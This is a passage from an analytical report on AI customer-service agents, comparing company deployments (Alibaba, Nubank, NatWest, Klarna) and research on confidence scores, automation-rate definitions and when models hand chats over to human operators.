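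Alibaba's customer service has also changed since the experiment. The company's *Taobao and Tmall’s 11.11 Shopping Festival Delivers Solid Growth for Brands* (2025) reports that a different service assistant, Dianxiaomi, handled 300 million queries during the festival. In May 2026, Alibaba connected its Qwen models to Taobao, with skills that include after-sales service, according to Global Times' *Alibaba integrates Qwen AI with Taobao*. Neither source includes customer ratings of the service.

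Greater ability alone might lower ratings. A more capable AI would need fewer technical handovers, but these did not lower ratings in the experiment. If the AI had finished half of the chats with technical handovers alone, and customers had rated them like its other solo chats, the average fall in ratings for AI chats would have grown from about 0.45 points to 0.64. To avoid this, a newer system has to be more pleasant to deal with as well as better at solving problems. Current models may well be both, but a lower transfer rate is not evidence that customers find them more pleasant.

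### Specialised supervisors or mixed roles

Wang and colleagues discuss having some of Alibaba's operators only supervise the AI. These specialists might notice trouble sooner and be more willing to step in. But they would spend their days with customers the AI had already frustrated, and could gradually lose the skills that come from handling whole cases. Lu told the Tuck School of Business that such operators would need extra training, incentives and recognition.

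The alternative is to keep the experiment's mixed roles, in which the same people supervise the AI and handle their own chats. This preserves the benefit to ineligible chats, but an operator busy with another customer may notice frustration too late. Wang and colleagues don't recommend one design over the other, and the experiment tested only mixed roles.

Their figures favour mixed roles while the AI's share is small. Even if specialists restored ratings in every AI-eligible chat to the human level, the average gain across all chats would be 0.412 × 0.058, or 0.024 points. By separating the roles, Alibaba might lose the benefit to ineligible chats, which is worth 0.091 × 0.942, or 0.086 points. Specialists become more attractive as the AI takes more chats, particularly if angry customers cost the company more than average ratings reflect.

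Alibaba could also keep the mixed roles and extend the quality bonus to chats that operators take over from the AI, so that operators no longer lose money by spending longer with an angry customer. Measuring the effect would have required a comparison group, but Alibaba gave the AI to all its operators on 1 September 2024, the day after the experiment ended. By then, the study's period for counting repeat contacts was still open for customers from the final week.

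## What other companies report: rollout rules, automation claims and reversals

Alibaba went from an experiment to a full rollout overnight, whereas Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank with more than 100 million users, starts each new version of its AI support agents on 1–5% of traffic. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five of these agents, which deal with card deliveries, overdue debt, credit limits, card management and product questions. During this stage, Nubank tracks customers' ratings, the error rate, how often the agent transfers a chat to an operator, and the self-service rate, which is the share of support needs resolved without an operator.

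### Nubank's triggers for handing over

Each agent follows routines adapted from the procedures Nubank's human staff use. If a customer asks where a new card is, the agent looks up the tracking data, compares it with the expected delivery date and asks questions that depend on the type of address, such as whether the building has a concierge. If that doesn't solve the problem, it offers a replacement card.

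The agent transfers the chat, with its full history, to an operator if the request falls outside its routines, or if the agent can't retrieve the data it needs or has low confidence in its reply. Later versions of the card-delivery agent also transfer customers who seem frustrated.

Ordinary code can detect missing data, but low confidence is harder to detect, and Gupta and colleagues don't explain how the agent measures it or how low it has to be before the agent escalates. If the model makes that judgment itself, changing the model could change which cases are escalated without anyone at the bank choosing that, because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models differ widely in how readily they escalate.

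With GPT-4.1, Nubank's card-delivery agent looked up the customer's data before replying, although its instructions didn't require this. With GPT-5, it didn't do so until Nubank added an instruction. Without the lookup, the agent couldn't have discovered that data were missing, so one of the triggers would have stopped working.

T-Tech sets its threshold from operators' verdicts, whereas Nubank's staff wrote their triggers in advance. Written triggers work before any operator has accepted or corrected anything. They can also catch unfamiliar requests that a trained critic may score too highly, as long as the agent detects that no routine applies.

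But Nubank's triggers miss confident mistakes on familiar requests. Suppose the carrier's records show that a card arrived, but it went to the customer's old address. The request fits a routine, the data are available and the agent's confidence may be high, so nothing triggers a handover. A critic could give that answer a low score if operators had corrected similar ones before. T-Tech can also raise τ when precision falls below its target. The paper describes no such setting for Nubank's triggers.

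### What happened in Nubank's live tests

Nubank compared ten versions of the card-delivery agent with the original in A/B tests, which send different customers to different versions. It started each version at 1% of traffic and then increased its share. It also ran live tests of the other four agents.

The rating in these tests is the transactional net promoter score. Right after a support contact, customers rate how likely they are to recommend the company, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less, so it ranges from −100 to +100. If 10% of all customers move from the bottom group to the top group, the score rises by 20 points.

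| Agent | Change in self-service rate | Change in AI's rating | AI's rating minus operators' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +29 | +37 | −10 |
| Credit limit | +7.5 | +4.5 | −7.1 |
| Card management | +4.8 | +38.3 | −1.1 |
| Debt management | +2.9 | +40 | −23.6 |
| Product explainer | −1.5 | +12.3 | −6.2 |

All changes are in points. The gains for card delivery are large, but the baseline was weak. The original agent could only search help articles or transfer the chat. It couldn't track a card or order a new one, so every customer who needed a replacement had to go to an operator. Later versions could reissue the card themselves, so the most common way of resolving these cases no longer needed a handover. This new ability must account for a good part of the 29 points, and it has little to do with better judgment about when to hand over.

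Gupta and colleagues note that a company can usually raise its ratings by transferring hard cases and frustrated customers and leaving the AI with the easy ones, but this lowers the self-service rate. If 50 of an AI agent's 100 customers would give it a 9 or 10 and 30 would give it 6 or less, its net score is +20. If it transfers 15 of the unhappy customers before they rate it, the score among the other 85 is +41, even though its answers are no better.

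In four of the five deployments, however, both the ratings and the self-service rate rose, so extra transfers can't be the main explanation there. In the fifth, the product explainer, ratings improved but self-service fell slightly. The researchers attribute the fall to failed requests to the language model, which is plausible for a change this small, but more transfers would produce the same pattern.

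The comparison with operators is less informative because Nubank measures the two ratings separately and operators get the cases the AI couldn't handle, including customers it has already annoyed. On the same cases, the operators' lead would probably be larger than the table shows. At Alibaba, where random assignment allowed a fair comparison, customers gave lower ratings to the chats the AI was eligible to take.

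The paper includes no sample sizes or margins of error for the live tests. This matters little for a gain of 37 points at a bank of this size, but a change of 2.9 or 4.5 could be noise. The winning version was also the best of ten, which takes some luck, so its measured gain is probably a little higher than its true gain.

### Screening versions before launch

Before trying a version on customers, Nubank uses language-model judges to check real or simulated chats for particular faults, such as failing to collect a full address for a replacement card. It drops versions that do badly. Three analysts labelled the chats that Nubank used to tune and test the judges. On chats held out from tuning, the judges matched the analysts' majority label 73% to 89% of the time, depending on the fault.

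The 89% accuracy is for the address check. Its published margin of error is zero, but that covers only repeated runs of the same judge on the same chats. The check had 90 labelled chats and 30% of them were held out, so 89% means 24 correct out of 27. With so few chats, the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 72% to 96%.

Even so, the judges seem good enough to compare versions. The two card-delivery versions that gained the most in live customer ratings had also cut the failure rate the judges reported by 20 to 25 points, while one version that barely improved in the judges' assessment gained almost nothing in customer ratings. The comparison covers only ten related versions of one agent, but it is better evidence for a screening test than most companies publish.

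### NatWest's triage agent

The case for handing over early is stronger when customers are in distress. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that the British bank NatWest built for people reporting fraud, scams and disputed payments. The agent asks questions, classifies the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive, and passes every case to the right specialist team. A second model checks for reasons to end the automated chat sooner, such as a customer who wants to stop or shows signs of vulnerability, and can then offer a direct phone line to specialists.

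For these early handovers, precision (the share of handovers that were needed) and recall (the share of needed handovers that took place) both exceeded 90%. The researchers tested the model on a set of trigger phrases, not live traffic, and counted how often it reacted correctly. They don't report how many phrases they used.

Recall might stay as high with real customers if they word their messages like the test phrases. Precision would probably fall, because it also depends on how common the problem is. If a test has 100 messages that call for a handover and 100 that don't, a model that correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 10 has 90% precision and 90% recall. At the same rates, among 1,000 customers of whom 50 are vulnerable, it would flag 45 of the vulnerable customers and 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of its 140 handovers would be needed, so precision would be 32%. The bank might accept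 that, since an unnecessary call with a specialist does less harm than leaving a vulnerable person with a chatbot, but it would need far more specialists than the test figures suggest.

NatWest's evidence on classification is also mostly synthetic. The researchers built "digital twins", language models that play customers using transcripts of old phone calls, and ran about 3,000 simulated cases. With GPT-5, the agent's classification accuracy was 30.6% higher than that of the bank's old phone menu (95% interval 27.1% to 33.9%). When the bank's own experts played the customers, the average gain over several rounds was 16%.

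Atreya and colleagues report a 30.6% gain in accuracy but not the accuracy itself. Their wording suggests that the gain is relative. In that case, if the menu was right 50% of the time, for example, the agent that replaced it would be right about 65% of the time, or about 81% if they mean percentage points.

They also had GPT-4.1 judge the conversations and compared its verdicts with people's. The two agreed on 79% to 92% of verdicts about qualities such as factual accuracy, but on only about 60% for empathy and frustration. The verdicts were yes or no, so random guesses would have matched people's half the time. The low agreement on empathy and frustration is a poor sign for any bank that wants to check automatically whether its agent is upsetting people. The paper calls the agent "deployed" in one passage and ready for deployment in others, and it reports no results from real customers.

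### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish payments company that offers "buy now, pay later" loans, launched an AI assistant in early 2024. In its first month the assistant had 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, according to OpenAI, which supplied the technology. It did work equivalent to that of 700 full-time agents, with satisfaction scores on par with human agents. Klarna also announced a 25% drop in repeat inquiries (Euronews, 2024) and expected a financial benefit of $40 million (Fortune, 2024). Customers could still choose to speak to a person.

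Klarna did the measuring itself and used its human agents as the baseline, but the people and the software were probably answering different questions. CX Dive quotes Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, as saying that the switch was possible because customers often asked simple things, such as whether they had paid. A later claim, that the assistant resolves chats in two minutes compared with eleven for human agents, has the same problem, because some of the nine-minute difference must come from people getting the harder cases.

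In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had gone too far in cutting costs. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carried the interview, describes a plan, piloted with two agents, to recruit people to work remotely so that customers could always reach a person.

Many readers took this as a verdict on the AI. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, wrote that the AI approach had led to "lower quality". Siemiatkowski's own words are less clear. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* quotes the complaint that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor when organizing this", followed by a sentence about investing in human support. "This" could mean the AI assistant or the cheap outsourced service around it.

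A week later Siemiatkowski denied that Klarna was retreating from automation. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, reports that the company was giving the assistant more work, including explaining to customers why Klarna had turned them down, while hiring people for the more demanding conversations. In an interview with Semafor, *Klarna on the fight for 'top of wallet'* (2026), Siemiatkowski again denied any retreat and added that customers who think a decision is unfair should be entitled to a human.

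| When | Work done by the assistant, in full-time agents | Monthly volume |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 700 | 2.3 million conversations |
| May 2025 | about 800 | 1.3 million "errands" |
| November 2025 | 853 | – |
| Mid-2026 | about 850 | – |

The November figure is from an earnings call covered in CXM's *AI-Powered Bank Klarna Shows off the Power of Intelligence* (2025). Taken together, the numbers support Siemiatkowski's claim that Klarna didn't scale the assistant back. They also show that it has grown slowly. The chief executive predicted in 2025 that the number of jobs' worth of work would continue to go up, but it was about the same in mid-2026 as in November, while language models had improved a great deal. (The 2026 figure may just be the old one from memory.)

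The second column is also a calculation, not a count of people. It implied about 3,300 conversations a month per agent in 2024 and about 1,600 errands a month per agent in 2025. One errand may take several conversations, or the assistant may now do harder work that would take people longer. If neither is true, the assistant handled 43% fewer requests while its "equivalent" workforce grew by 14%.

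The assistant's share of the work was also almost certainly well below its two-thirds share of the chats. In May 2025 Klarna still outsourced customer service to what Siemiatkowski called "the few thousand human agents". If that meant 2,000 to 3,000 people working full time, an assistant doing the work of 800 agents handled between 21% and 29% of the total. This range is rough, because the people may also have answered phones and emails, which the chat figure leaves out, and some may have worked part time.

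Klarna's headcount does not show how much customer support the company has automated. Klarna reported for the fourth quarter of 2025 that its headcount had fallen by 49% since late 2022, but that headcount never included the support agents its AI assistant replaced, because they worked for outside firms. Klarna's CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, says those agents moved on to other clients.

### One day's traffic, five automation rates

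"Two-thirds of chats" and T-Tech's 45% of sessions measure different things. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 customers contact a company in a day. Of these, 150 immediately ask for a person and get one. The AI takes the other 850, transfers 250 of them to operators and finishes 600 alone. Of those 600 customers, 420 have their problem solved, 130 give up, and 50 leave with a wrong answer that they believe. Over the next week, 60 of those who gave up and 20 of those with a wrong answer write again.

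| Measure | Customers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Handled: the AI took part | 850 of 1,000 | 85% |
| Finished without a human, among the AI's chats | 600 of 850 | 71% |
| Finished without a human, among all chats | 600 of 1,000 | 60% |
| "Resolved": no human and no repeat contact within a week | 520 of 1,000 | 52% |
| Problem actually solved by the AI | 420 of 1,000 | 42% |

All five rates are correct, and a company could publish any of them as its automation rate. The last is the one customers care about and the hardest to measure, because the company has to find out what happened to people who stopped writing.

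A customer who gives up counts as a success in the first four rows, except that the fourth row leaves out those who write again within the week. Suppose the company makes the button for reaching a person harder to find, and 100 of the 250 customers who would have been transferred give up instead. Half of them never write again. The share finished without a human rises from 60% to 70% and the "resolved" rate from 52% to 57%, even though the AI solves the same number of problems and 100 more customers go without help that day. A drop in repeat inquiries, like the one Klarna announced, is good news only if customers aren't giving up more often.

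Most published rates correspond to one of the first four rows.

| Company | Published figure | What it counts | Nearest measure in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | two-thirds | customer service chats the assistant handled | handled |
| T-Tech | 45% | sessions in automation mode that ended without an operator, including those that timed out | finished, among the AI's chats |
| Alibaba | 35% of AI chats, about 2% of all chats | chats the AI completed with no handover | finished, with either denominator |
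| Nubank | up 29 points for card delivery | support needs resolved without escalation | resolved |

The 35% and 2% in Alibaba's row describe the same chats with different denominators. Nubank's stated definition is the most demanding, but Gupta and colleagues don't explain how the bank determines that it resolved a need. They also publish only the change in the rate, so the card-delivery agent's rate could have risen from 20% to 49% or from 60% to 89%.

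These definitions may soon affect what companies pay. *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service* (Tutova, 2026) reports that Zendesk, which sells customer service software, is betting on "outcome-based" pricing for AI, in which clients pay for results. If the company in the example paid for each chat that met its definition of "resolved", it would pay for 520 chats, including 100 in which the customer gave up or received a wrong answer.

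## Which confidence score to trust: two experiments

None of these companies has published how much more or less it could automate with a different confidence score. Two controlled experiments from 2026 are more informative, though neither involves customer service. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) compared eight scores for one model's answers and calculated how many answers a system could automate with each score at a given precision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju let eight models decide when to hand over, rather than setting a threshold.

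### Eight scores for one model's answers

In the first experiment, Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight Google model with about 2 billion parameters, answered 10,705 test questions. All but 164 were from SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer is a phrase in a passage that the model receives with the question. The other 164, from the TruthfulQA dataset, were multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Software graded every answer against reference answers and marked 81% as right.

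The trained internal score uses the model's hidden state, a list of numbers that a language model computes at each token before predicting the next one. By the last token of the answer, this list (2,304 numbers for Gemma) can reflect the passage, the question and the whole answer. Alves and Vermeersch multiplied each number by a weight, added up the results and converted the total into a probability. They left Gemma unchanged and learned only these weights, using about 75,000 graded answers to other questions. This took less than two minutes once they had stored the hidden states.

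Companies that rent a model from a supplier usually can't see its hidden states, so Alves and Vermeersch also built three text-only scorers. A separate program converts the passage, question and answer into numbers, and a classifier learns from the graded answers which combinations tend to be right. The scorers differ only in their classifier, which is logistic regression, a random forest or XGBoost. The last two combine many decision trees.

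The other four scores are not trained on graded answers. Token probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities that Gemma gave to the tokens of its answer. Stated confidence is a number that Gemma writes next to its answer. For the judge score, Gemma receives its own answer in a separate call, writes a one-sentence reason, and then writes a probability that the answer is right.

The last score comes from a typed-decision model, which returns a probability instead of text. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes Jev, a commercial model of this type that can estimate, for example, how likely it is that a customer is asking for a refund. Its developer trains it for calibration. Alves and Vermeersch tested Laya, an open-weight alternative, without training it on their data.

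| Score | Ranking (AUC) | Calibration error | Coverage at 90% precision | At 95% | At 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained internal score | 0.88 | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Text-only, random forest | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Text-only, XGBoost | 0.80 | 0.27 | 75.2% | 17.8% | 4.2% |
| Text-only, logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.23 | 74.6% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
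| Typed-decision model | 0.74 | 0.07 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer gets the higher score. Calibration error is the average gap, across ten score bands, between the scores in a band and the share of answers in it that are right.

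At 95% precision, the trained internal score covers 62.1% of answers, and no other score covers more than 22.7%. A gap this large is hard to predict from the AUC column because AUC counts every pair equally. Coverage at 95% precision depends on the highest-scoring answers, where an error rate of one in fifteen is too high. At 90% precision, the gap is only about ten points.

A better score also raises the share of wrong answers among those sent to reviewers. At 95% precision, 43% of the answers left for review are wrong with the trained internal score, compared with 24% with the random forest. That 24% is not much higher than the 19% among all answers, so reviewers using the random forest would spend most of their time confirming correct answers.

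The result comes from a single small model, and almost all of it concerns questions whose answers appear in the passage. On the misconception questions, where Gemma had to rely on its own knowledge, the judge had an AUC of 0.66 and the trained internal score 0.62, but 164 questions are too few to show which is better. The judge was the same 2-billion-parameter model, and a larger judge might do much better. Both researchers work for Egen AI, the consulting company that funded the study, and they haven't released their code.

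The comparison doesn't include a critic like T-Tech's, a language model fine-tuned to predict the verdict. Such a critic also reads only text, but fine-tuning can adapt all its parameters to the task, while the text-only scorers use a fixed, general-purpose encoder. Its coverage could be closer to 23% or to 62%.

### Well calibrated and still useless

The three scores with the lowest calibration error had the lowest coverage at 95% precision. Stated confidence had a low error because it mostly stayed close to 0.8 whatever the answer, and Gemma is right roughly 80% of the time. A threshold of 0.5 on stated confidence accepted almost every right answer, but also 91% of the wrong ones.

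The typed-decision model's scores are spread over a wide range and closely match how often its answers are right. Reaching 95% precision with calibrated scores requires a group of answers whose scores average 0.95. Laya had such a group, but it contained only about 20 of the 10,705 answers. The group that met the 90% target was much larger, so coverage falls from 57.3% at 90% precision to 0.2% at 95%.

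The Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, combines calibration and ranking in one number. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. It splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability error} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability error is the squared gap between the confidence scores and how often the answers are right. Resolution measures how far the accuracy in each band of scores differs from the overall accuracy, and it is zero if every band has the same share of right answers. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. For a model that is right 81% of the time, it is 0.81 × 0.19, or about 0.154.

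The trained internal score has a reliability error of 0.07 and a resolution of 0.064, so its Brier score is 0.07 − 0.064 + 0.154 = 0.16. The Brier score for stated confidence is 0.006 − 0.012 + 0.154, or about 0.15. A company that chose the method with the lower score would pick stated confidence and automate nothing at its 95% target.

### What rescaling repairs

Calibration is easy to improve afterwards. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to a sample of graded answers and uses it to convert each score $p$ into a new one:

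$$p_{\text{new}} = \sigma\big(a \cdot \text{logit}(p) + b\big).$$

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, σ is its inverse, and the graded answers determine $a$ and $b$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the scores stay the same. A positive $b$ raises every score, which corrects underconfidence.

Rescaling reduced the trained internal score's calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006 and its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09, the lowest of the eight. Stated confidence also became almost perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score stayed at 0.15 because it had poor resolution, which rescaling can't improve. When $a$ is positive, the curve always rises, so rescaling doesn't change the order of the answers or the coverage at 95% precision.

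A company could still use the trained internal score without rescaling it, provided it didn't read the score as a probability. In the test, a threshold of 0.53 was enough for 95% precision. Setting the threshold at 0.95 because the target was 95% would have sent many good answers to reviewers. The cost rule, however, needs the rescaled score.

The scores were too low partly because Alves and Vermeersch gave right answers less weight in training, to make up for wrong ones being rarer. They also graded training answers more strictly than test answers. Each training question had one reference answer, while test questions had 1.7 on average, so a correct answer in different words was more likely to be marked wrong in training. Grading the test answers by the stricter standard lowered their accuracy from 81% to 74% and cut the reliability error by about half. Operators who reject good messages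 over wording have a similar effect on a critic's scores, and a company can correct it in the same way if it has a sample of more reliable verdicts.

### Scores with only a few values

Stated confidence took only 8 values across the 10,705 answers, and the judge's score took 13. Alves and Vermeersch call this score collapse. A threshold can separate answers only if their scores differ, so a score with 13 values allows at most 13 levels of coverage above zero. About 50 answers received the judge's highest scores, and nearly all of them were right. Lowering the threshold to the next score added so many wrong answers that precision fell below 90%, so the judge covers 0.5% of answers at all three targets.

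Larger models and special training don't necessarily prevent this. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined reasoning models trained to state calibrated confidence. In mathematics, the models' stated confidence gave between 15 and 22 usable thresholds. Fan and colleagues instead reserved two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and used their relative probability as the score, which gave 372 usable thresholds. T-Tech's critic similarly uses the probability of the token "accept" as its score, so T-Tech can adjust τ in small steps.

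Some of the newest models still give nearly everything a high score. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six leading models questions about financial documents and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 answers a score of at least 90, and 83% were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave 97 of 123 answers at least 90, and 95% of those were right, compared with 65% of the answers it scored between 80 and 89. Automating only answers scored 90 or higher would have covered 79% of Fable 5's answers at about 95% precision, but would have filtered out none of GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes.

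A higher threshold might have caught some of them. The test had only 41 questions, each asked three times, and Sánchez found that the grading software had marked some correct answers as wrong. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, the share of correct answers in Fable 5's top band fell to 89%, so even the better of the two scores was less reliable on a harder task.

Larger models and more reasoning usually produce better confidence scores. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the larger model in each generation gave better scores than the smaller one, and that more reasoning effort broadly improved scores within the GPT-5 family. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models tested, did worse than models from the previous generation. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated its confidence on logic problems before and after solving them. The scores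 were worse after solving, with AUC falling from 0.767 to 0.695 and calibration error rising from 0.341 to 0.472.

This may be because working through a problem makes a model more committed to its answer, whether or not the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence followed a model's decision to answer or abstain more closely than it followed correctness. The zero coverage in Alves and Vermeersch's test is therefore too pessimistic as a general assessment of stated confidence. In Chatrath and colleagues' clinical audits, two equally accurate agents needed very different amounts of review, which is another reason to test stated confidence separately for each model.

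### Token probability depends on how it is read

Token probability takes little compute. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, it ranked answers as well as the text-only scorers did, but only when they averaged it over just the answer's tokens. Gemma's output also included formatting and an explanatory sentence, which made up four-fifths of the tokens. Averaging over all the tokens reduced the AUC from 0.80 to 0.64, because most of them have little to do with whether the answer is right.

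How well token probability works as a confidence score also depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took fixed answers from five open-weight models on four datasets and measured their token probability after different prompts. The average AUC was 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence for the same answers had an AUC of 0.702, which is higher than token probability after the bare question but lower than after the original prompt.

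This probably explains some of the disagreement among earlier studies about which score is better. It also makes a comparison between a critic and a policy's own confidence, like T-Tech's, hard to interpret unless you know which tokens and which prompt were used to compute the policy's score.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that simple linear scores based on hidden states beat stated confidence in open-weight models across three domains. The advantage over stated confidence therefore isn't limited to Gemma or SQuAD, although the size of the gain in coverage might be.

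### Losing coverage on unfamiliar questions

Alves and Vermeersch then applied the scores, without retraining, to 8,724 questions from six other datasets. These included biomedical texts, film plots, school reading tests and science textbooks. Gemma's accuracy fell from 81% to 65%, while the trained internal score's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.83.

With the threshold left at 0.5, the precision of the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88% on the new questions, and coverage fell from about 65% to about 47%. A company that kept its old threshold would have automated a smaller share of the questions, with 12 errors in every 100 automated answers instead of 5.

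Choosing a new threshold restored 95% precision but reduced coverage to 20.7%. This is a best case, because Alves and Vermeersch chose the threshold using the same answers they used to measure the result. None of the other seven scores covered more than 0.4%.

A rough calculation can separate the effect of harder questions from the effect of worse ranking, which the reported results don't do. It assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give the measured AUC. It predicts coverage of 65% on the familiar questions and 20% on the new ones, close to the actual figures of 62.1% and 20.7%. If accuracy had fallen to 65% but the AUC had stayed at 0.88, predicted coverage would be 35%. By this estimate, about two-thirds of the loss in coverage came from Gemma making more mistakes, and the rest from the score being worse at finding them.

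A better score would therefore recover only part of the lost coverage. A bank that launches a new product may need to improve the policy's answers about that product before automating many of them.

Precision was 88% overall, but it also varied widely between datasets. At the unchanged threshold, 94% of accepted answers were right on a dataset of simple factual relations, but only 75% on DROP, which often requires counting or arithmetic. On the textbook questions, precision was 89%, but only 21% of the right answers passed the threshold. DROP needs a higher threshold and the textbook questions could use a lower one, so no single adjustment would fix both. Giving each cluster of issues its own critic and threshold, as T-Tech does, avoids this problem as long as each cluster has enough data.

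Confidence scores for larger models can also fail to transfer to a different kind of task. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested two models, with about 20 and 30 billion parameters, that judged whether programs were correct. They trained several scores to predict when those judgments were right, but none transferred reliably between a set of algorithm puzzles and a set of practical programming tasks.

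Scores that predicted whether the program itself was correct transferred better. But Campos and colleagues found that this was largely because the scores were low for problems on which the model tends to fail. The scores were much less useful for ranking several solutions to the same problem. A customer support critic with this weakness could have a respectable overall AUC while giving low scores to refund disputes in general and failing to separate good replies from bad ones.

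### When the model chooses for itself

Many agents have no separate confidence score. The model decides whether to escalate based on its instructions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested these decisions on loan applications, Wikipedia comments, film ratings and hotel bookings.

Each test has two turns. In the first, the model makes a prediction. In the second, it considers that prediction along with an accuracy figure supplied by the researchers, and either acts or escalates. The accuracy at which it escalates half the time is its implicit threshold. Because the researchers supply the accuracy figure, a model that escalates more often than another at the same figure must be more cautious, not just less sure of its prediction.

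The implicit thresholds ranged from about 53% to over 100%. A threshold above 100%, which comes from extending the fitted curve, means the model would escalate more than half the time even if its prediction were certain to be right. When an error is four times as bad as a check, the best threshold is 75%. A model with a threshold of 53% will usually act on a prediction with a 60% chance of being right, which saves one check but has an expected loss from errors equal to 1.6 checks. A model with a threshold above 100% will usually escalate a prediction with a 95% chance of being right, using one check to avoid an expected loss equal to 0.2 checks.

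Thresholds differed widely between models from the same family. Those of Qwen3.5-9B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B were 25 percentage points apart, and those of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini were 38 points apart. Switching between the two GPT-5 models to save money or improve answers could change a company's escalation rate more than any deliberate adjustment it was likely to make.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also asked the models to estimate their own accuracy. The estimates were usually too high, and each model's average estimate was between 76% and 97%. Overconfidence and caution can offset each other. A model that overestimates its accuracy by ten points and has an 85% threshold escalates like a well-calibrated model with a 75% threshold. A company watching only the escalation rate would see nothing wrong until a new type of case increased or reduced the overconfidence.

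In another experiment, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*) found an implicit threshold without telling the model its accuracy. They first had GPT-4o answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and calculated its confidence from token probabilities. They then asked the same questions with an extra option to abstain. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its earlier confidence was about 77%. Its abstention rate changed gradually around that point. According to their fitted curve, it would still abstain about 27% of the time when its confidence was 20 points higher, and would still answer about 27% of the time when it was 20 points lower.

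This vagueness loses much of the information in the model's confidence. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but this raised its accuracy only from 63.7% to 69.1% on the questions it answered. Its token probabilities had an AUC of 0.90. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, answering only the 43.4% of questions with the highest token probability would have given an accuracy of about 94%. The real figure might be lower, but a fixed threshold on the score would very likely have worked far better than letting the model choose when to abstain.

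Kumaran and colleagues also showed that a model's internal confidence causes its choice to answer or abstain. In Gemma 3 27B, they derived a pattern by comparing confident and unconfident answers, then added it to the hidden state. Strengthening confidence this way reduced abstentions to 7.0%, and weakening it raised them to 66.5%.

Writing a threshold into the prompt can change when a model abstains, but the wording matters. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain if their confidence was below a given percentage. This worked for GPT-4o, but with the same wording Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that worked best. A company that wrote "escalate if you are less than 90% sure" without testing it could have almost no safeguard.

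### Teaching a model to use costs

Telling Qwen3.5-9B how much worse an error was than an escalation helped noticeably only when the model also used extended reasoning, and even then about one choice in five was wrong. In another of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's comparisons, combining this information with extended reasoning raised the share of choices that minimised expected cost from 64.7% to 87.1%. The remaining choices were wrong even though the prompt contained both numbers needed to calculate the right one in a few steps.

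Fine-tuning on written-out calculations worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the model on hotel bookings, loans and Wikipedia comments, then tested it with errors that cost 2 to 50 times as much as a check. With the original wording, it made the best choice 100% of the time, even on film recommendations, which were not in the training data. When the prompt was reworded or stated the costs in dollars, it still made the best choice at least 98.3% of the time.

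But when the prompt no longer included the accuracy figure, the share of best choices fell to about 84% on both hotel bookings and loans. The model still followed the steps and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The invented number usually does no harm when an error is as bad as 50 checks, because the threshold is then 98% and any accuracy in that range leads to escalation. When an error is only as bad as four checks, the threshold is 75%, so the model acted on nearly everything and only 48% to 68% of its choices were best.

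The fine-tuning therefore didn't teach the model to estimate how likely its prediction was to be right. A deployed system has to make that estimate for every case, because no researcher supplies it. A trained score is better suited to this task.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a content moderation design that separates estimating whether a decision is right from applying a threshold. A second model makes the estimate for the first model's decision, using signals that include the first model's stated confidence. Software then compares the estimate with a threshold. The researchers chose this threshold by trying different values on held-out data and comparing the total cost of errors and reviews. T-Tech's system has the same structure, but its threshold is set to meet a precision target.

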